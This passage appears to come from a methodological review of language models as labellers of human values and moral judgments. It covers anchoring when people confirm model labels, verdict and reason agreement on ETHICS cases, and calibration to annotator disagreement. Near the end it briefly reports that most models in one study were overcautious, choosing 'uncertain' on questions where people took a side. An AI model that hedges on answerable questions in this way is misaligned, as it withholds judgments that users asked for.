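Carelessness does not seem to explain this. People who saw suggestions failed test questions about as often as the others and felt more confident in their answers. They also spent longer on each quote, 66 to 79 seconds compared with 54, partly because they had to rate the suggestions as well. The F1 of another model, Llama 3.1, rose just as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

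Each person took part under only one condition. The paper does not explicitly state that assignment was random, but differences between groups of crowd workers are unlikely to explain a doubling of agreement. It is less clear that the assisted labels were worse. Interpreting quotes with a list of 20 themes is hard, and the suggestions may have helped people understand the themes or notice things they had missed. That explanation is less plausible for some themes. On "health education and support", GPT-4's F1 against unaided people was only 0.20, which looks more like a different understanding of the theme than a few oversights. The community workers who wrote the list had also labelled quotes from the conversations, and comparing both groups' labels with theirs would show which group came closer.

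People's mistakes are easier to identify when a task has right answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Everyone saw suggested figures, some of them wrong, so the experiment shows what makes people rely on suggestions but not how they perform without them. People sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments made no consistent difference. Participants randomly assigned to correct every error they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than the others did. Islam and Goldwasser's form also required extra work after a "no" but not after a "yes".

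Beck and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people's errors were more systematic when they corrected suggested labels than when they worked alone. This is a serious drawback when counting values, because random mistakes by many people can partly cancel out in a total, but if everyone accepts the same mistaken reading of sanctity, the whole error remains.

### What confirmation can still show

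Showing people the model's labels should save time, and it can catch gross errors. The evidence on time is mixed. Islam and Goldwasser's volunteers reported that explanations at least halved their time, but their actual pace ranged from about 36 to 108 seconds a tweet, and Schroeder and colleagues' timings showed no saving. A small team may still prefer the method because it is easier to run. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), a study of labels for sentiment and emotion, tried both methods with two annotators. The annotators reviewed 40 texts with the model's labels visible and later labelled without them, but the researchers returned to visible labels for the remaining 160 texts.

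The case that checks catch errors is stronger. GPT-4o labelled the tweet "Pentagon to require COVID vaccine for all troops by Sept. 15" as an appeal to authority, explaining that the Pentagon was protecting the troops' health. The tweet only reports a fact, and Islam and Goldwasser use it to show why people still need to check the labels. A model can also correct people. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of labels for speakers' traits, a model caught cases that annotators had missed while working through large batches, such as an Italian speaker's remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. The earlier human labels were usually right when present, but they often covered only about half of the true cases in the texts chosen for re-checking. These texts had conflicting labels, so the miss rate was probably lower on ordinary texts.

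When checkers can see the model's label, their rejections are stronger evidence than their acceptances. Seeing a label inclines people to accept it, so a person who rejects it has probably found a real problem. But people accept tolerable labels as well as good ones. Suppose 80 of 100 labels match what people would have chosen unaided, and checkers accept all 80 along with 12 of the other 20. The confirmation rate is then 92%, though the blind agreement rate is 80%. All eight rejections are informative, but the checkers miss 12 doubtful labels. For the same reason, the 98.8% validation figure for labels of the values in Claude's conversations is hard to interpret without knowing what the checkers saw.

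A better procedure is for annotators to label each item before they see the model's label, as they did in *WhoSaidIt*. This gave the researchers an independent judgment and still let them use the model to find oversights. It takes as much work as blind labelling, but a team can do it on a random sample and only confirm the model's labels on the rest. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on educational data, suggests sending people the labels in which a second model has little confidence. This directs effort to doubtful cases but would miss errors that both models make confidently, so it cannot replace the random sample.

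### People judge a model's account of their own values

The checkers so far judged other people's words. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) asked 20 people about values that a model had inferred from their own conversations. Inferring a person's values is harder than labelling those expressed in a sentence, but these checkers knew things about the writer that no outside rater could. The participants, mostly in their early twenties, chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a friend. They also filled in Schwartz's 57-item values questionnaire. A model then answered the same questionnaire on each person's behalf, using only the chats, and gave its reasons.

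Eighteen of the 20 participants agreed that a map of topics from their chats represented their values accurately, and 13 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. When shown two charts of their values without being told which was which, five preferred the model's to the one from their own questionnaire. Some had good reasons. One had misread several questions, and another thought she had chosen too many middling answers.

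The model did less well against the questionnaire answers. On the six-point scale, its score matched the participant's exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two scores picked at random would match exactly 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the model did better than chance, but not by a great deal.

The rate of near matches was also misleading for some values. For independence of thought, the model came within one point 75% of the time, but its weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.01. This is probably because nearly everyone scored high on this value, so the model could come close without distinguishing between people.

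Participants disputed inferences that rested on thin evidence. The model labeled one man as caring little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap but good kebab, but he had rated the importance of wealth at 5 out of 6. Another man liked to provoke the chatbot to see how it would react. The model labeled this as a desire for power over people, but he said he was only curious. A third man rated caring for nature at 6, and the model gave it a 2. He had talked about meditation and expected the model to connect that with caring for nature.

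One participant had independently rated the security and stability of his country at 5. The model gave it a 2 and explained, in its usual first-person style, that the subject was "not really something I think about". The fluent explanation led him to doubt his own answer, and he said that it was "really true". But the topic had never come up in the chats, and the model had treated its absence as indifference.

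The participant may have been right to change his mind, since people do describe themselves as they would like to be. But he agreed after reading the model's argument, so his agreement is not independent support. Yun and colleagues separate perceived alignment from actual alignment, and warn that explanations may have inflated acceptance. The questionnaire answers are better evidence because participants gave them before seeing the model's account, although a questionnaire is also an imperfect record of anyone's values.

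One part of the study gives a fairer test of acceptance because it included deliberately wrong answers. Participants rated how much four unlabelled replies to a question sounded like them, from 1 to 6. On questions they had written themselves, replies based on their chats averaged 4.83, and replies written to express the opposite of their views averaged 2.27. Replies based on randomly chosen values still averaged 3.70, above "a little like me", and some participants said these were pleasant or general enough to fit anyone. The evidence that the model captured something personal is therefore the gap of about one point between 4.83 and 3.70, not the high rating alone. Researchers who ask people to confirm value labels could likewise mix in labels known to be wrong and count how many the checkers accept.

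## Moral verdicts and the reasons given for them

The tests described so far scored a model on the values it named. Researchers more often score only its verdict on a case, such as whether an act was wrong or an excuse was good enough. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found that all but one tested verdicts, while 33 also collected justifications. If a model can reach the same verdicts as people while naming different values, a good verdict score is weak evidence that its value labels match theirs. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues looked for such mismatches by asking people and models for both the verdict and the reason.

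### Five hundred cases from ETHICS

The cases come from ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* and built it from scenarios written mostly by crowd workers. Its five domains cover different moral judgments. Commonsense morality cases are about whether an act was wrong, and deontology (the ethics of duty) cases are about whether an excuse for not doing something is reasonable. Justice cases concern what people deserve or may expect. Utilitarian cases compare two situations to decide which is better, and virtue cases concern whether someone showed a given trait.

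From each domain, Machidon and colleagues chose 100 cases that seemed to depend on moral considerations rather than on plain facts or word matching. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, as did seven models. The researchers call Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 the frontier group. The other four are smaller open models, two from Google's Gemma family and two Slovene-centred models based on Gemma, called GaMS.

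How labellers gave reasons depended on the domain. Those who judged a commonsense act wrong ticked one or more of ten principles: harm, veracity, promissory fidelity (keeping promises), justice, reparation, beneficence, gratitude, self-improvement, freedom and respectfulness. The list goes back to the philosopher W. D. Ross's prima facie duties, which bind unless a weightier duty overrides them. For excuses, labellers chose one status (impossible to fulfil, irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong), then could add principles if the case seemed a moral one. For justice cases, they chose one reason from a list that included "deserved" and "not deserved". In the other two domains they wrote free text, which Machidon and colleagues left out of the comparison, so the results on reasons cover at most 300 cases.

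### Is 88.9% better than 88.1%?

Claude matched the human majority on 88.9% of verdicts, Gemini on 88.7% and ChatGPT on 88.3%. The best open model reached 85.9%, and the other three scored between 78.5% and 80.0%. Two human raters gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time, so the frontier models appear to agree with people slightly more often than people agree with each other. The kappas seem to strongly support this, at 0.85 to 0.86 for the frontier models and 0.755 among people.

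The models' kappas are not comparable with the human kappa because they correct for different levels of chance agreement. The kappa formula implies that about 22% of verdicts would match by chance for the models and about 51% for the humans. A level near 51% is expected when there are two options, while the 22% probably comes from pooling the differently named verdicts of all five domains. At the human chance level, Claude's kappa would be 0.77, barely above the human kappa of 0.755.

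The raw percentages don't measure the same thing either, because a majority is usually easier to match than a single rater. When three people choose between two verdicts, they either all agree or split two to one. Two of the three pairs disagree in each split, so pairwise agreement of 88.1% means that the raters split on about 18% of cases. One of the three is outvoted in each split, so the average rater matches the majority 94% of the time. That is well above Claude's 88.9%, but the raters' figure is inflated because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority.

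A fair comparison would compare Claude with individual raters. If Claude sided with the majority on every split case, it would match a randomly chosen rater 83% of the time. If it agreed with every unanimous panel and made all its errors on split cases, it would match 90% of the time. The human figure, 88.1%, is between these, so the published totals don't show whether Claude or a human rater agrees with people better.

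*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to settle this. Omar and colleagues note that a score against the majority has no known ceiling, because individual people don't always match the majority either. Their test draws three human labels for each item, swaps one at random for the model's, and compares agreement before and after the swap over many resamplings. By default, the model passes if the swap raises disagreement by no more than 10%, with allowance for sampling error. An earlier version, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025), sets each rater aside in turn and checks whether the rater or the model is closer to the remaining people. Omar and colleagues designed theirs for data in which different people label different items, as they did here. Claude would need to match a single rater about 86% of the time to stay within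 the margin, and it could fall on either side of that. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 95 with the best prompt for each.

The high agreement on verdicts was also partly due to how the cases were selected. Hendrycks and colleagues avoided ambiguous dilemmas, had several workers relabel each example, and threw out examples with low agreement. They filtered on verdicts and not on reasons, so people were always likely to agree more about verdicts.

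### Jaccard overlap between reasons

Two people can tick different numbers of principles, so simple matching doesn't work well. Machidon and colleagues used Jaccard overlap: the number of labels both raters chose, divided by the number that either chose. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (2026) gives the formula as J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. For example:

- Rater A ticks harm and respectfulness.
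- Rater B ticks harm and promissory fidelity.

They share one principle out of three, so the overlap is 0.33.

The measure ignores principles that both raters left blank. This is sensible for a list of ten principles when most are left blank, because counting shared blanks would make raters seem to agree more than they do. But the measure does not correct for chance agreement. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, simulated raters who ticked labels without regard to the item and scored their agreement with a stricter measure related to Jaccard overlap. The score rose from 0.35 to 0.79 as the share of labels ticked rose from 20% to 80%.

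| | Principles, commonsense cases (Jaccard) | Principles, excuses (Jaccard) | Status of the excuse (share of pairs agreeing) | Justice reason (share of pairs agreeing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among people | 0.420 | 0.265 | 0.632 | 0.727 |
| Among frontier models | 0.687 | 0.478 | 0.767 | 0.760 |
| Among open models | 0.566 | 0.297 | 0.522 | 0.573 |
| Between people and models | 0.350 | 0.235 | 0.537 | 0.648 |

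The last row pools all seven models, so it is not the frontier models' score.

### A stolen car at the toll booth

In one deontology case, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" The driver replies, "No because I stole this car." All three raters and all seven models rejected the excuse. Two raters marked it irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether the driver owes the toll, but every model marked it morally wrong.

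The models' answer is defensible, because theft is wrong and the form allowed only one status. The same answer is harder to defend when someone refuses to walk the dog because they walked him yesterday. All three raters again chose "irrelevant", but several models rejected this as morally wrong, although it is merely a poor excuse. The models also favored "morally wrong" overall, with frontier models choosing it 57.0% of the time and open models 55.8%, while people most often chose "irrelevant", at 37.9%.

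When people added principles to an excuse, they named promise-keeping most often, in 26.9% of their mentions. Models named it far less, and named harm, respectfulness and justice more. Part of this difference may come from the status labellers chose for each case, because they added principles only to cases they treated as moral. The models could therefore add principles to cases like the stolen car, which most human raters had marked as irrelevant. Those extra mentions would lower promise-keeping's share of the models' total even if the models named it whenever people did.

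For commonsense wrongs, harm made up 34.7% of the frontier models' mentions and 41.3% of people's, which runs against Machidon and colleagues' conclusion that models put more weight on harm. Respectfulness made up 25.7% of the models' mentions and 18.4% of people's, while people named promise-keeping and truthfulness more often than the models did. The models' lower share for harm doesn't necessarily mean they overlooked it, because a model that ticks harm as often as people do and then adds respectfulness will show a lower share for harm.

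In justice cases, people chose "deserved" more often than "not deserved", 52.0% to 37.3%, while the frontier models were almost evenly divided, at 44.0% and 46.0%. This difference is poor evidence that people and models give different reasons for the same verdict, because their verdicts also differed. In one case, all three raters thought that someone who sold a customer a nice truck deserved the customer's recommendation, but the frontier models labelled the expectation unreasonable. A labeller who rejects the claim will naturally choose "not deserved".

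### People disagree about reasons too

Machidon and colleagues read the low overlap between people and models as a sign that they rely on different moral grounds, and argue that it isn't just noise because the human verdicts were fairly stable. But the human reasons were much less stable. On commonsense principles, overlap falls 0.65 short of a perfect score between people and models, and 0.58 short among people, so most of the disagreement would remain if another person replaced the model. The same is true of the principles given for excuses, where the shortfalls are 0.765 and 0.735. The difference is proportionally larger in the two single-choice fields, where people disagree with each other a little under four-fifths as much as they disagree with models.

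Some of the overlap among people is also due to chance. If each rater ticked one principle at random, at the rates people used, two raters would overlap by at least 0.22 on commonsense cases and 0.13 on excuses. A kappa-style correction for this leaves human agreement at no more than about 0.25 on commonsense cases and 0.15 on excuses. Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where human agreement reaches 0.2, since below that there is little agreement for a model to preserve. Agreement on the principles people gave for excuses is probably below that threshold.

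The overlap scores therefore only modestly support the claim that models name different values from people. The choice of "morally wrong" over "irrelevant" is better evidence, since both groups of models favor the same answer by a wide margin. However, the human group was five people with a broadly Central European background, and another five might mention promises less.

There is clearer evidence that the three frontier models, each made by a different company, resemble one another more than people do. Their labels overlapped by 0.687 on commonsense principles and 0.478 on excuses, compared with 0.420 and 0.265 among people. Ticking more boxes could account for part of this difference, because two labellers who each pick one of ten principles at random overlap by 0.10 on average, and two who each pick three overlap by 0.20. But the frontier models also agreed more than people did on the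 status of an excuse (77% against 63%), where everyone made a single choice. The difference nearly disappears on justice reasons. The open models agreed with one another less than people did in both single-choice fields, so the frontier models' uniformity does not extend to every language model.

Other studies also found little variety in models' reasons. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, put six classic dilemmas to 13 models and sorted the answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86% of the models' answers fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% of people's. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for stealing food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. However, language models assigned the stages, and they may assign a high stage to any answer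 that mentions rights and dignity. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) reports that models draw on a narrower range of values than people do when giving reasons about personal dilemmas. Two such models that name the same value may share the same error, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the label is right than agreement between two people.

### Whether the stated reason produced the verdict

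A model that selects "respectfulness" as the reason for its verdict may have reached the verdict some other way and then produced a reason to fit. Machidon and colleagues accept this and claim only to compare the reasons that people and models express. Snoswell and colleagues found no study in the literature they surveyed that had checked whether a model's justifications were the actual basis for its verdicts. Kasat and colleagues found that justifications and choices were broadly consistent across their 13 models, but some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, justified their choices with arguments from a higher stage of moral reasoning than the choices themselves reflected.

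People's explanations are open to the same doubt. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a conjuring trick to reverse two of their answers. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and many then argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers. So when a model's reasons differ from people's, either set of reasons may have little to do with how the verdicts were reached.

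Doubt about a model's reasons matters less when the model is labelling other people's words. If a post complains about a broken promise, the label "promise-keeping" is correct however the model arrived at it. The doubt is serious for anyone who treats a model's reasons as evidence of the model's own values, or expects them to predict its verdict on the next case.

### Checking the values as well as the verdict

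Suppose a researcher has a frontier model read thousands of letters to an advice column, mark whether each writer was wronged, and name the principles at stake. People check the verdicts and agree with 89% of them. If the model named principles as it did in the commonsense cases, respectfulness would still make up 25.7% of the published table, compared with 18.4% if human raters had named the principles, an overstatement of two-fifths. Broken promises would look rarer than human raters would have found them. Checking the verdicts would not reveal these errors in the values, which are what the researcher set out to count.

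A verdict score doesn't help much in choosing a model, either. Claude's and Gemini's verdict scores were 0.2 points apart, but Gemini's mix of reasons was considerably further from people's than Claude's was. Comparing the mix of reasons can also miss errors, because it uses only the total share of each reason. A model could name promise-keeping exactly as often as people do but attach it to the wrong letters. To catch such errors, the researcher needs several people to label the principles in a sample of letters without seeing the model's answers, and then has to compare their labels with the model's letter by letter, one principle at a time.

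## Personal dilemmas and interviews on which human raters disagree

A labeller model is calibrated to disagreement when its probabilities match the split among raters. If three of five readers see a broken promise in a letter to an advice column, the model should give the label "broken promise" a probability of about 60%, rising to nearly 100% if all five do.

### Scoring a 60–40 split

Suppose model A gives "broken promise" a probability of 98% for the divided letter, and model B gives it 60%. Both choose the majority label, so they have the same accuracy, but their log losses differ. For each rater, log loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that rater's answer. It is close to zero when that probability is high and large when that probability is close to zero.

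| | Model A (98%) | Model B (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for each rater who said yes | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Loss for each rater who said no | 3.91 | 0.92 |
| Average, with 60% yes and 40% no | 1.58 | 0.67 |
| Total variation distance from the raters | 0.38 | 0 |

The last row uses a simpler measure. If p is the raters' share for each label k and q is the model's, the total variation distance is

TVD = ½ × Σ |p(k) − q(k)|

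For a yes/no question this is just the gap between the two percentages, here 0.98 − 0.60.

Log loss is awkward to average over many texts because the result depends on how divided the raters were. Model B's prediction is perfect but has a log loss of 0.67, while a perfect prediction for a unanimous letter has a log loss of zero. Learning With Disagreements, a competition for systems that predict how raters split, used log loss (under the name cross-entropy) in earlier editions. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report that the organisers replaced it with distance measures because it behaves counterintuitively.

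Calibration more often means that a model is right as often as its confidence implies. To measure this, researchers group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. A model can do well on this measure and still miss every disagreement among raters. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is 100% sure of the majority label when 40% of raters reject it. Its calibration error is zero because the majority label counts as correct.

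### Three ways to get a distribution

Language models compute a probability for each possible next token, a small unit of text. If the answer is a single word, a researcher can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" from one query, but companies often withhold them. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) tested 19 language models, including current Claude and GPT models, through commercial interfaces and got usable token probabilities from none of them.

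A researcher can instead ask a model the same question many times and count the answers. This only works if the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, is high enough for the answers to vary. The third method is to ask the model directly what share of people would say yes.

Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, point out that people disagree because they differ in perception, culture and context, while temperature only changes how widely one model's answers spread. Sampling a model 40 times is therefore not equivalent to asking 40 people. Asking the model to predict how people's answers would split avoids this problem, though the prediction can still be wrong.

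### Verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* compares sampled answers with people's verdicts on real dilemmas. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset comes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In one dilemma, a parent declined to help pay for a brother's graduate school despite being able to afford it. The dataset has 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts, about 32 per dilemma, and each verdict comes with the commenter's reasons.

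Language models may have seen these posts in training, and they tend to side with whoever tells the story. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma neutrally, and kept only the 7.2% of retellings that it did not recognise as forum posts in any of three checks. This largely removed the bias towards the narrator. However, the models judged these retellings, whereas people judged the original posts. Readers of the two versions mostly agreed on basic facts such as who was involved and what they did, but a change of tone could still alter a verdict.

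Each model judged each dilemma at temperature 1, as many times as people had judged it. The researchers then compared the share of model judgements that found the behaviour acceptable with the share of human judgements that did. The difference between the two shares is the total variation distance for a yes/no question. The best result came from a "council" that pooled answers from all the models. The last two rows of the table, which are not from the paper, are rough estimates of what two very simple strategies would score, given that the dilemmas are spread evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity.

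| | Average gap, most divided dilemmas | Average gap, all dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Council of models | about 0.30 | 0.22 |
| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Always giving the majority's verdict | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Always predicting an even split | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The paper's main finding is that the models matched people well when at least 90% of commenters agreed, and that the match worsened steadily as consensus fell. But any model that rarely changes its answer would show the same pattern. If a model always gives the majority's verdict, the gap between its answers and people's equals the minority's share, which grows as agreement falls. The researchers report that even the best models often kept giving one answer. The models may have done this while understanding the difficult dilemmas, so the decline doesn't show that they misunderstood them.

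The overall averages are poor. Always predicting an even split would have done as well as the GPT models and better than the Claude models, whose best score was just under 0.3. Setting the temperature to zero made every model worse, and GPT-4o-mini's gap rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Its answers no longer varied at that setting, and always siding with the majority would have given a gap of about 0.25, so it presumably sided with the minority on a fair number of dilemmas. All the models have since been superseded, and newer ones may do better.

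Agreement among people does not guarantee that models will agree with them either. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' relationship advice with Reddit's and found that the two differed most on the posts where commenters agreed most. In many of these posts a partner was controlling, and the top comments overwhelmingly advised leaving, but the models were less likely to give that advice. The two studies may differ because advice to leave has more serious consequences than a verdict on who was in the wrong.

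### Sixty values, extracted by a model

The researchers also compared the values in people's reasons with those in the models' reasons. They extracted the values with a language model, an adapted version of Value Kaleidoscope, which identifies the values at stake in a situation. It found 3,783 distinct value expressions, some as specific as "emotional well-being of Michael". Software grouped these into 73 loose clusters by similarity of meaning, and GPT-4o-mini named the clusters and moved misplaced expressions. Five students then merged and corrected the categories, and four of them arrived at the same 60 values.

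People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, including autonomy, care and honesty. But the top ten made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions, compared with 5.5% of people's.

The students checked the categories, not the labels on individual comments, so the contrast depends on how well the extraction model labelled both kinds of writing. Language models tend to name values outright, such as respect for someone's autonomy, which makes their writing easy to label. Reddit comments are often sarcastic or leave their point unstated, and if the extraction model can't interpret them reliably, its labels will scatter across many categories. Some of the apparent variety in people's values could therefore be labelling error.

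The gap was also much smaller within single dilemmas. On a scale from 0 (every mention names the same value) to 1 (mentions are spread evenly), people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46. Much of the difference between 81.6% and 35.2% therefore seems to come from models repeating the same few values across dilemmas. Models probably still draw on a narrower range of values than people do. Machidon and colleagues found similar uniformity among frontier models that ticked principles on a list, so no extraction step could have caused it.

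The researchers narrowed the gap by giving the models sets of values. For each topic, they calculated how often people invoked each of the 60 values. For each answer, they then used those frequencies to draw a random set of weighted values and told the model to judge by it. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.24 to 0.11 on 300 new dilemmas. This suggests that differences in values account for part of the disagreement in people's verdicts.

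The researchers report that the gap for the most divided dilemmas fell from 0.31 to 0.05, which is harder to believe. Even if a model's probability of answering "acceptable" exactly equalled the human share, the proportion of "acceptable" answers among 32 random answers to a near-even dilemma would differ from that share by about 0.07 on average.

### Six experts read twelve interviews

Interviews are harder to label than forum comments because people seldom state their values when they talk about their lives. *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues, 2026) used twelve two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and families. The work was partly for investors, who wanted to know how consumers' priorities were changing. Six experts, among them anthropologists, economists and investment specialists, each marked the most prominent values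 in every interview, and the researchers then mapped those values to Schwartz's ten. Agreement among the experts was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.389.

The reference for each interview was the three values with the most votes. Four open models each named a top three under eight combinations of prompt wording and interview length (whole or in segments). To estimate how well a person could do, Kostina and colleagues scored each expert against the combined judgment of the other five and called the average the human ceiling.

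| | F1 (right values, any order) | Rank-biased overlap (order matters) |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3 | 56.6 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.3 | 52.1 | 34.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 24.9 | 17.9 |

Each list compared has three values, so an F1 of 58.2 means that the average expert matched about 1.75 of the three. Qwen3 matched 1.70. Picking three of the ten values at random would match 0.9 on average, an F1 of 30, so DeepSeek did worse than chance. The models were much further behind the experts when they had to put the values in the right order.

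Calling the average score of individual experts a "ceiling" is misleading, because an expert with typical views would score above it and a model could too. Combining three models raised F1 to about 55, which is 8 to 10 points above the average single model but no better than Qwen3 alone. The single-model average is only 46 because it includes DeepSeek's low score.

To compare uncertainty, Kostina and colleagues measured how much each model's choice of values varied across the eight prompts and how much the choices varied among the experts. They then checked whether the values that varied most for a model also varied most among the experts. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if both orderings were identical, was 0.46 for Qwen3 and between 0.31 and 0.38 for the other models.

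Even these modest correlations may overstate how well the model's uncertainty matches the experts'. If neither the experts nor the model ever see hedonism in an interview, neither varies on it, and that match raises the correlation even though it involves no uncertainty. DeepSeek varied almost exactly as much as the experts (0.254 against 0.252) but mostly chose the wrong values, so a similar amount of variation doesn't show that a model's labels are accurate. Qwen3 and Llama varied less than the experts, which Kostina and colleagues interpret as overconfidence.

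All four models also assigned security far more often than the experts did. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the experts may have overlooked something. The models could equally share a bias, and with twelve interviews and no outside standard, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right. An investor relying on the models would conclude that these families were more preoccupied with security than the six experts' combined readings suggested.

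### Training a model on the split

The models described so far were not trained on how raters divide. In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) trained smaller models on three sets of human labels. Two are the moral foundations corpora of tweets and Reddit comments. The third has about 9,000 arguments that 38 people labelled using a set of 20 values. Falk and Lapesa trained one version of RoBERTa, a compact text classifier, on majority labels and another on soft labels.

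They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes/no label is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when raters split evenly. Entropy is 0.97 for a 60–40 split and 0.14 for model A's 98–2 split. The correlations below show whether the model was uncertain about the same texts as the raters.

| | Distance from raters: majority / soft labels | Entropy correlation: majority / soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments (20 values) | 0.134 / 0.122 | 0.16 / 0.25 |
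| Reddit comments | 0.113 / 0.103 | 0.29 / 0.41 |
| Tweets | 0.119 / 0.117 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

Soft labels helped on all three sets, though barely on tweets. The distances are not comparable with the 0.22 for moral verdicts, because most texts express few of the listed values and a model can come close to the raters on most labels by answering "no".

Training on disagreement also had drawbacks. On Reddit comments where the raters agreed, the model trained on soft labels was often too uncertain. It also did slightly worse at predicting the majority label on every dataset. For the raters whom models usually match worst, it improved results only marginally on the arguments and tweets, and on Reddit its F1 score fell from 0.67 to 0.62.

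Falk and Lapesa then asked what made raters disagree. Raters disagreed more on longer and more complex texts and, in the two moral foundations corpora, on ironic ones. They disagreed less on texts with personal stories. Together, the measured text features explained only 3% of the variation in disagreement on the arguments, 10% on Reddit and 18% on tweets. The rest could come from the raters' own values and experiences, from carelessness, or from text features that nobody measured. The datasets contain no information about the raters that would help to decide between these explanations.

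Using only a few raters per text adds more noise. If 60% of all readers would say yes, three randomly chosen readers will all agree 28% of the time, and five will all agree 9% of the time. Many texts that would divide a larger group therefore appear to have a clear answer. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) treats this as a general problem in estimating entropy from a few annotations. If a model is trained or scored on three raters per text, some of its apparent excess uncertainty may be correct.

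### Can models predict where people will disagree?

Ni and colleagues ran the broadest test of this question, with hate speech, emotions in Reddit comments, and preferences between chatbot answers. Labeling these depends on judgment in a similar way to labeling values. They tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

Asking the model to predict how raters would split came closer to their actual split than sampling its answers did in 92.5% of paired comparisons, and it identified the divisive texts better in 95%. Sampling was better at finding the majority label. Taking the most frequent of several sampled answers, a common way to improve a labeller model, may therefore make disagreement harder to see.

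Reasoning had mixed effects. Ni and colleagues tested ordinary chat models, with and without an instruction to think step by step, against DeepSeek's R1 models, which learned to reason at length on problems with checkable answers. The table shows the average gap between predicted and actual splits among raters, using prompts without worked examples and texts where at least a third of raters were in the minority.

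| | Chat model, direct answer | Chat model, step by step | R1 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that R1-style training harms predictions where people disagree strongly, and the R1 models won only 18% of their comparisons with chat models on these texts. The results in the table are less negative. The R1 models did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, but on four of the five tasks they beat chat models that answered directly. When examples were added to the prompt, the R1 models did worse relative to the chat models.

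The problem is probably the training rather than reasoning itself. Ni and colleagues read 40 responses and found that R1 usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the labelling guidelines the same way, while the chat model took into account that people's backgrounds differ. R1 dates from early 2025, so the result may not hold for current reasoning models.

None of these averages is good in absolute terms. Since the minority share on these texts was always between a third and a half, a constant prediction of 50% would never have been off by more than 0.167. But nothing in a model's input indicates that the texts were selected for disagreement, and a constant 50% would do badly on ordinary texts. Small models trained on thousands of human labels came closer than the chat models' average on all five tasks except hate speech.

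Inoshita and colleagues found a similar advantage for human labels on emotions. They sampled GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller models 40 times per text, and the entropy of the models' answers correlated only weakly with the entropy of the raters' answers, at 0.20 to 0.24. A RoBERTa model trained on the same dataset reached 0.47. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 spread out GPT-5.4-mini's answers and brought them slightly closer to people's on average, but it did not make the model better at identifying the texts on which people disagree, as its entropy correlation stayed at about 0.21.

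Some evidence suggests that models can detect divisive questions when they are allowed to express uncertainty. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) offered an "uncertain" option and found that models were less certain on questions that split three human annotators. Most models were also overcautious, choosing "uncertain" on many questions where people took a side. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports that models also disagree with one another more on texts that divide human coders.

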